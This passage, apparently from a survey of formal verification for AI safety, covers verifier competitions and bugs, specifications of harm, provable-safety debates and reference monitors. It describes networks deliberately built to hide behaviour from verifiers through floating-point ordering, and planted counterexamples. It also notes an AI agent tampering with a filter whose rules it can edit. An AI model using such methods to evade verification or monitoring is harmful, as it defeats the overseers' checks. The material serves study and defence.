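Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, which makes it hard to compare networks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it also has more than twice as many unsettled images. If all the unsettled images were robust, its figure would be almost 75% and the other network's just under 73%. So the wide network could be the more robust of the two, but 1,000 seconds per image wasn't enough to find out.

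Certified training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 right, while the networks certified at 8/255 get about 57%. A certified accuracy of 66.04% represents 6,604 separate theorems, each about the inputs close to one test photograph. For a photograph the network has not seen, the 66% is a statistical estimate.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of it. One benchmark uses a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its tasks, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of the 45 tasks, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Memory is also a limit because the standard tools need the weights and the bounds to fit on one graphics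 processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin stored the weights in pieces across two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on some networks and gave exactly the same bounds.

### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much every other token contributes to the result. To compute these weights, it multiplies uncertain quantities together, which linear bounds approximate poorly, and then applies a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and add up to 1.

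*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a proof that fails if the verifier ignores the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4, and we want to prove that the first is always the largest. Going by the ranges alone, the first and second could both be 0.5, so the proof fails. But the lowest possible values add up to 1, so every weight must be at its lowest, and the first is the largest by 0.2. As with h₁ and h₂ above, the proof from ranges alone fails because the bounds omit a connection between the quantities.

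Several groups have found tighter bounds for transformers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) verifies many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage over them grows with network depth. The transformers tested are often tiny, though. VNN-COMP's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers, and its designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They also removed the images that were easy to verify and those with a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to perturbations of size 1/255 for 123 of the remaining 200 images.

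Another benchmark, safeNLP, verifies only the last step of a language system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to numbers, and drew a box around the results. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model, so they guarantee nothing about a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

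Zhang and colleagues analysed the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They tried to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input tokens change very slightly. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared that token with the 19 next most likely ones, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

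The changes they allowed were at most 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover swapping even one word for another, let alone whether the model's text is true or harmful. The results also fall short of a strict proof. The method replaces the model's layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the error. The limit that Zhang and colleagues can prove is very loose, so for these results they estimated the error from samples and doubled it as a safety margin. They then searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and change size, 150 of them on GPT-2, and found none. This is good evidence, but it is the kind that testing provides. Some open models now have a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as this GPT-2 model.

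### Bugs in verifiers

Like any program, a verifier can have bugs. The dangerous ones make it unsound, and they are hard to notice because normally only a counterexample exposes them.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 tasks on the transformer benchmark. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 and got full marks. The 77 extra proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound tools.

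SobolBox, another entry, samples inputs and reports a proof if the outputs it has seen stay well within the limits. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". It still got the maximum score on two benchmarks because its answers agreed with the other tools' answers. The scores measure how often a tool is right on these tasks, not whether its method guarantees a right answer.

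SoundnessBench tests verifiers on a set of tasks that includes networks trained to have a counterexample at a known input, hidden from the usual search methods. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these tasks must be wrong. When the benchmark was introduced in 2024, it exposed bugs in three established verifiers. The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench tasks, some with planted counterexamples. SuperSimple, which searches with a standard attack, found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45. Ordinary testing, even when careful, can likewise miss a flaw that somebody has deliberately trained into a network.

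Ladner and colleagues count the incorrect results for the main track. Agate has 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN have one each. These aren't all false proofs, because the count includes cases where a tool reports a violation without giving a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, an error that wouldn't have led anyone to trust a bad network. The five tools not listed may have bugs that these tasks didn't trigger.

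Vibecheck, one of those five, came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If AI can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, there will probably be many more of them than experts have time to examine.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. It is a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the network at the start of this section, a certificate for "y is at most 2.5" could contain:

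- the split into x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂;
- for the first case, the formula y = 2x₁ and the instruction to multiply x₁ ≤ 1 by 2, which gives y ≤ 2;
- for the second case, the formula y = x₁ + x₂ and the instruction to add x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, which also gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that the formulas match the network, and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't have to find the split into cases, which is the hard part. It can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof. The main drawback is the certificate's size, because it needs an entry for every case left at the end of branch-and-bound, and there may be a great many.

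Several verifiers, including NeuralSAT and Marabou, can now produce certificates. Since a checker may also have bugs, Desmartin and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof system, and proved that it accepts only correct certificates. A user of this checker has to trust Imandra and the description of the network, but not Marabou.

VNN-COMP requires tools to support each reported violation with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. It does not yet require certificates for reported proofs, and accepts them unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

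### The network that runs

Even a perfect certificate leaves the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues raise. They prove that bounding the exact-arithmetic network need not bound the deployed one, and a small extension of their example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ shows why. Suppose a neuron computes

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

Suppose a network's output is the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then 2⁵³ + 2, then 2. The usual 64-bit format can store all of these numbers exactly, so even a careful interval calculation gives the range from 2 to 2, and the verifier can correctly prove that the exact output is at least 1. But if the deployed system starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time, neither has any effect, because the result rounds back to 2⁵³ each time. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives an output of 0.

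Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network will still round.

Szász and colleagues misled the verifiers with networks that recognise handwritten digits and contain hidden neurons of this kind, which scramble the labels. On one graphics processor, a version of the network got 0.11% of the test images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten, with the same weights. Each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks, including one that responded to the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

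Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, and the hardest one for verifiers never misbehaved in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. In an ordinary network, changing the order of additions usually alters the output only slightly, which matters when the output is already very close to the limit. Such cases do occur, and Szász and colleagues cite other researchers who made networks misclassify inputs just by reordering the operations.

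Since 2026 the competition's organisers have checked every counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, they give full points to the tool that reported the counterexample and do not penalise tools that reported a proof. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control tasks, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while two other tools reported 17 violations each. At least one task was therefore reported as both proved and violated, but no tool lost points, probably because of this tolerance.

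One remedy is to fix the deployment environment completely, including the number format, the rounding rule and the order of every operation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows exactly the same order. Fixing the order rules out much of the parallel hardware that makes large networks fast, and any software update could change the order.

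Fixed-point arithmetic is more robust. It stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available space. Multiplication can still require rounding, but the error has a known limit, which the verifier can add to its bounds. Engineers have to convert the network first, and because conversion changes the weights slightly, the proof must be about the converted network.

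### From one decision to unlimited time

All the proofs so far concern a single output. A controller produces a sequence of outputs, and each one changes the situation for the next. A car could satisfy a reasonable-looking rule at every step and still end up too close to an obstacle to stop.

VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024, connects the two levels. Before considering the network, control engineers describe the physical system with equations and derive a control envelope, which states the permitted actions for every situation. They then prove, in a formal logic for systems that combine physics with software, that any controller staying within the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The proof uses an invariant, as the proof for Euclid's algorithm does.

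Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and its controller makes one decision per second. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. The invariant is that the distance to the obstacle is never less than the stopping distance. If the controller holds that speed for one second, the car covers another 20 metres, so it may do this only if the obstacle is at least 60 metres away. Otherwise the controller must brake. As long as every decision follows this rule, the invariant still holds when the next decision is due, and the car never hits the obstacle.

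The envelope then becomes the network's specification, which requires the network to output a permitted action for every distance and speed that satisfy the invariant. This is a property of single outputs, so a network verifier can try to prove it without simulating the car's motion or requiring the engineers to analyse the network. If it succeeds, VerSAILLE's main theorem combines the two proofs into one that the car is safe for unlimited time with this network as its controller.

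Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which divides a nonlinear question into linear ones that existing verifiers can handle, without losing soundness or completeness. They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For some scenarios they proved safety over unlimited time, and for others they found the network unsafe and mapped the regions where it fails. The proofs hold for aircraft that move exactly as the equations describe.

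## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

A proof about equations supports a claim about a real flight only if the equations describe that flight well enough and the proven property is the one people care about. The equations might not account for gusts of wind, for example, or for pilots who respond late. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can meet both conditions for general-purpose AI.

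### Writing "never gives harmful advice" as a formula

The outer part of this specification is easy to write:

for every conversation c and every reply r that the chatbot could give, not Harmful(c, r).

The difficulty is in defining Harmful. One option is to compare what happens after the reply with what would have happened without it. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, mentions specifications of this type, which limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For a chatbot, r would count as harmful if

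P(the user comes to harm, given r) > P(the user comes to harm, given no reply) + δ,

where δ is a small extra risk that society accepts. To check this, a verifier needs both probabilities for every possible user. Advice to take aspirin for a headache is fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, who may not mention it. The choice of δ matters too. If it is one in a million, a chatbot that gives a billion replies could cause about 1,000 extra injuries and still meet the specification. And because the formula covers only harm to the user, instructions for burgling a neighbour's house would pass.

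Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. That would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings. A developer could instead train a second network, h, to score replies for harmfulness, and specify that h(c, r) stay below 0.01. This is precise enough to prove in principle, but the proof would be about h's scores rather than harm itself. A score that tracks harm well in ordinary conversations may stop tracking it once a system is optimised to score well, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Heavily training a chatbot to get low scores may teach it to give harmful replies that h misses.

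Learning the specification from people's choices has a different problem. Most kinds of data fit several explanations, no matter how much is collected. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise, or she may be afraid of lifts. Watching her in a building with only stairs and a lift will never show which, so a system that has to choose for her in a building with an escalator could choose wrongly.

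Specifications are easier to write for narrower tasks, and sometimes easier for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest starting with targets such as "nobody can gain access to this computer without valid credentials". Even this specification leaves a gap, because an intruder who talks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

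Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem is not specific to proofs. This is a fair point about training, which usually needs some numerical target, but it is less convincing for testing, because human judges can often recognise a harmful answer without first defining harm. However, they can judge only the answers they see, whereas a formal definition would cover all of them.

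### When the world model is wrong

The earlier bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the world model's chance of being wrong at each step, comes from multiplying probabilities. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right there, it is also right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, the probability that the model is right at all n steps, and that the proof therefore applies throughout, is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

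| ε | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

A controller that makes one decision per second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. Over that many steps, the guarantee is 37% with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 99.9% with ε = 10⁻⁹. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next one. This helps if the developers correct the model in between. If they just verify the system against the same model again, a thousand periods of 1,000 steps still give an overall guarantee of 37%.

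The calculation holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. An average error rate is not enough. Suppose a sensor glitch happens exactly once in every million steps, at an unpredictable moment. The chance of a glitch at any particular step is 10⁻⁶, but the chance of getting through all million steps without one is 0, while the calculation gives 0.37. If we know only that the chance of an error at each step, taken separately, is at most ε, we can guarantee only that the chance of n steps without an error is at least 1 − nε. Over a million steps, that bound is 0 for ε = 10⁻⁶ but 0.999 for ε = 10⁻⁹, so the distinction matters much less when ε is very small.

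Someone also has to estimate ε. If the only evidence is observation, it takes about three billion steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 10⁻⁹. At one step per second, that is 95 years. A thousand identical machines could do it in five weeks, provided that their conditions are representative of those the system will meet later. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

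Planning with a model can make its errors more frequent. If the model underestimates how slippery one mountain road is, a route planner using it will choose that road too often, and the error rate will be higher than the one engineers measured on other routes.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every error in the model as a violation even though many are harmless. But it doesn't account for the possibility that the specification is wrong.

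### The case for proof

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, make the boldest case for proofs. Their argument has four main premises:

1. No AI can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is, and people can check a proof cheaply without trusting whoever found it.
2. AI will soon be able to write software and prove it correct, quickly and at scale.
3. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove that certain actions cannot occur.
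4. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that only proof can guarantee control of very powerful AI. In their proposal, secure hardware would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, make a weaker claim. They accept bounds on probabilities as well as absolute proofs, and they want guarantees to be one part of a portfolio that also includes testing.

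The prediction that proofs would become easier to produce has held up well. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI also had to write the code, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with people, verified parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in four weeks. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, they found no new vulnerabilities in those parts. On older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that they prevented the protocol from being verified. The project did not cover the whole app.

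Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, grants that AI should write verified software. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is about whether this makes powerful AI safe. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly agree, and expect the verified programs will generally not be neural networks. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs.

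The disagreement is about how good that code would be. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it can't, companies would keep using networks for those tasks and the risk would remain. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that networks have an advantage because they are easy to train, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they have learned. His example of a current project, Signal, is conventional software that people already knew how to write, so it is weak evidence that a translator or a chatbot could be rewritten this way without losing much of its ability.

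Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verified tools would not stay mere tools. Someone could turn a powerful advisory system into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action is best, passes the answer to a robot, and repeats. Tegmark and Omohundro respond by requiring proofs at the hardware level, so that the robot or computer won't execute unapproved instructions, but this protects only against machines that contain the check.

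### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The most serious dispute is about premise 3. An early version of the objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is manageable because current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where most machines operate, and the specification can require the system to stay within them.

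Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on more practical difficulties. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, a verification tool had guaranteed that certain internal errors would not make the onboard software fail. Nobody had proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Biology is harder still, and Dickson argues that exactly predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the virus and a human body over years, starting from detailed measurements of that body.

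DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro write that biochemical design AI should not synthesise anything without a proof that it is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It is much easier to prove that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, because that proof needs no simulation of the body. This is close to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But experts have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof does not show that they decided correctly.

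Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a model makes those beliefs explicit, so others can inspect and challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them more likely to be true. Different methods also depend on different assumptions. For example, someone can test-drive a real car without a theory of its brakes.

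Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the stronger reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true value is 12 or 49. For the same reason, engineers need only limits on the starting conditions, not perfect measurements. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. Any safety property that holds in such a model also holds in reality.

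The drawback of overapproximation is that a model can allow too much. Suppose the model of the earlier car, which brakes at 5 metres per second squared, lets any nearby pedestrian step into the road 2 metres ahead of it. Even with instant reactions, the car is then provably safe only if it passes pedestrians at 16 kilometres per hour or less. If the engineers assume that pedestrians never do this, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs after a ball. Overapproximation works in applications where a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful.

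Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, approximating the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat some human players, which shows that a crude model can be useful, but as Ammann notes, the model had no certified limit on its error. The prospects look worse for human minds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allowed people to respond to a message in any way would be sound, but almost no message would be provably safe under it.

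Dalrymple and colleagues give two further arguments that good models are possible. The first is that the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. However, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work. The second is that a world can be simpler than a good strategy for acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can describe a strong player's strategy that briefly. This is a reason to model the world instead of trying to understand the network, and it is most persuasive where people know all the rules, as they do in chess.

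Engineers can also design systems so that proofs about them are easier. They can put a machine in a fenced area, limit its speed, or have it accept only a few kinds of command. Each choice removes something that the model would otherwise have to describe. This approach works well for a factory robot but poorly for a chatbot that people use because it can discuss anything.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem gives

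Tegmark and Omohundro base premise 4 on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. He showed that in first-order logic, the standard language for mathematical axioms, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have finitely many states, and conclude that an unprovable safety property can be violated.

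If the axioms describe a finite digital computer completely, listing every state and every transition, then either a safety property can be proved by checking all the reachable states or some run violates it. So no finite digital design is safe but unprovable in principle, which is a point in favour of the case for provable safety.

The finite number of states is essential. A program with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and the safety property could be that it never reports one. If the axioms are consistent, the program satisfies this property, but the axioms can't prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove their own consistency. On a real computer, the search eventually runs out of memory, so running it to the end would settle whether the property holds.

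The proof that the theorem guarantees may be too long for anyone to find or store. The number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory has more than two billion digits, so checking them all is infeasible. Many properties, such as the correctness of Euclid's algorithm, have much shorter proofs, but the theorem does not guarantee one. An attack is therefore possible if no proof exists, but we cannot conclude that an attack is possible just because nobody has found a proof.

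Outside the computer, the axioms that the argument depends on have to describe the world. If the axioms for a delivery drone put no limit on wind speed, it is impossible to prove that the drone stays out of closed airspace, because they allow a wind of 1,000 kilometres per hour, which no attacker can produce. It is more dangerous for the axioms to wrongly rule out a strong gust, because the drone can then cross the boundary despite a valid proof that it won't.

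### What undecidability rules out

Some critics instead argue that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible, usually starting from Rice's theorem. Applied to safety, the argument is that for any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q with its outputs removed and then does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when Q never stops. A procedure that could decide safety for every program could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

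This rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every system, but a developer needs only one system and a proof that it is safe. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but x + 1 = 3 clearly has one. seL4's developers wrote a kernel that they could prove correct, so they did not need a verifier for arbitrary operating systems.

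Melo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers restrict AI to finite programs that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against this solution in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, where AGI means a system that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself without limit. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no procedure can decide whether a logical statement is true in all finite structures. But he accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, though the computation could be infeasible in the worst case. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee for a developer who needs one only for a particular machine.

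His stronger argument is about systems that change. He proves that, for certain update rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next update preserves its safety. He concludes from this that a guarantee can be certified to last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

A small example shows that this conclusion goes too far. Suppose each update adds one to a program's answers, and the safety property is that the program always answers and never answers 1,000. A program that always answers 999 becomes unsafe at its first update, and no procedure can decide for every program whether an update preserves the property. But a program that always answers 1,001 will answer 1,002 after one update, 1,003 after the next, and so on. Every version is clearly safe, even though the program never stops changing.

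A self-modifying system can use the same idea by installing a new version only when a checker accepts a proof that the version is safe and will keep the checker in place. Gumbau Mezquita rightly classes such methods as sacrifices of generality, since the system will reject some safe updates that it cannot prove safe. He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be simple, even though finding the proof may take great intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that is only 300 lines long.

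Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove the narrower result that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

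In the simplest version, a program G asks the system A whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. If A never makes false claims, it cannot answer yes, so G stops. People who trust A can use this argument to conclude that G stops, but A can never say so. The result limits what a safe system can answer, in this case a question about one specially built program. It does not prevent us from proving that a system is safe, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser, practical definitions may still allow all three goals together.

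So the undecidability results don't settle the practical dispute. They show that a developer must give up some generality to get a proof, but not how much, and the loss could still be too great for a useful general-purpose system.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. One team, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), aimed to coordinate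 millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the learning method the team uses because the method lacked safety guarantees.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the next stage of the programme's machine-learning strand, which would have paid a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into the tools and widened their scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

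Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason in the May 2026 thesis, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient. It aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

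ARIA chose cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and results come faster in information technology. Neither reason implies that guarantees are infeasible, and the thesis still lists power grids, medical devices and robots among possible later applications. The choice also avoids much of what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticise. A firewall's specification is comparatively easy to write, and most of its environment is digital, so the programme could succeed there without showing that anyone can model a human body or a conversation.

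Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable. She lists how much of this work AI can do as an open question, since the answer depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.

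## Enforcing a property by the design around the network

Architectural enforcement means arranging a system so that every relevant action passes through a mechanism that blocks violations of a property, whatever the neural network does. The property holds as long as the mechanism works, even if the network is opaque, badly trained or under an attacker's control. In much the same way, a firewall can protect a power station without anyone having to understand the attacker's software.

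### Reference monitors

The conditions for such a mechanism come from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel of experts how to stop a malicious user who could write and run any program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gives the panel's answer, a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

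- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the monitor, the checks are worthless. Any program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions. If the monitor is too big to analyse, nobody can tell whether it works correctly or whether the system always invokes it.

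Anderson shows how a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer, failed. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was not an adequate monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse and testers had already broken into it several times.

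A neural network can't serve as a reference monitor in this sense, because nobody can analyse it completely. The other two conditions are easy to break by accident. A drone's filter isn't always invoked if a maintenance mode sends commands straight to the motors. An AI agent can tamper with its filter if the filter's rules are stored in a file the agent can edit.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (*Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000) worked out which properties a monitor can enforce if it receives each step just before a program takes it and either allows the step or halts the program. His example is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file. If the program tries to send a message while the bit is 1, the monitor halts it.

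Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. The argument follows from what a monitor has to work with:

1. It receives one run, so it can't enforce a requirement that compares different runs, such as secrecy.
2. It has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must halt it, even if some continuation would put things right, because that continuation may never come.
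3. When it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired later. For example, a monitor can stop a shop from doing anything else once a customer has paid, but it can't make the shop deliver the goods.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the program. One is "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer", because the clock keeps running after the program halts. This limit matters a great deal for physical machines. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour keeps moving when its software halts, so the designer has to supply something safe for the car to do next.

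A monitor that can edit a run can enforce more properties than one that can only stop it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor must be sound, meaning that the resulting run always satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that a run that already satisfies the property keeps its meaning. Suppose a program must pay for everything it orders. This is not a safety property, because the program may still pay for an unpaid order later, so the violation isn't permanent. An editing monitor can hold back each order until the program pays, then release the order and payment together. If the program never pays, the supplier never receives the order. The paper proves that editing monitors can enforce some liveness properties, and some properties that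 are neither safety nor liveness.

Holding an action back works only if the delay does no harm and the program can continue without the result. This is often true of orders and emails, but a monitor can't hold back a robot's emergency turn to check whether the turn is the right move.

### Filters with a safe fallback

The usual design for physical machines is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system keeps the safety of the simpler controller and gains the features of the other.

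Sorting a list is an easy case. An unverified program tries to sort the list within a time limit, and a checker then tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails, the system runs a slow sorting program that has been proved correct. The combination always gives a sorted list, no matter how the unverified program works.

A machine can't throw away a bad action after taking it, so the filter has to step in while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Engineers therefore define a safe set of situations that contains no accidents, and prove two things:

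- From any situation in the safe set, the fallback keeps the machine in the set.
- The filter accepts a proposed action only if the machine is certain to be in the safe set afterwards.

A machine that starts in the safe set can never leave it. The proof is by invariant, like the one for Euclid's algorithm, and doesn't involve the network. But it does depend on the description of how the machine moves, the sensors, and the code and wiring of the filter and fallback.

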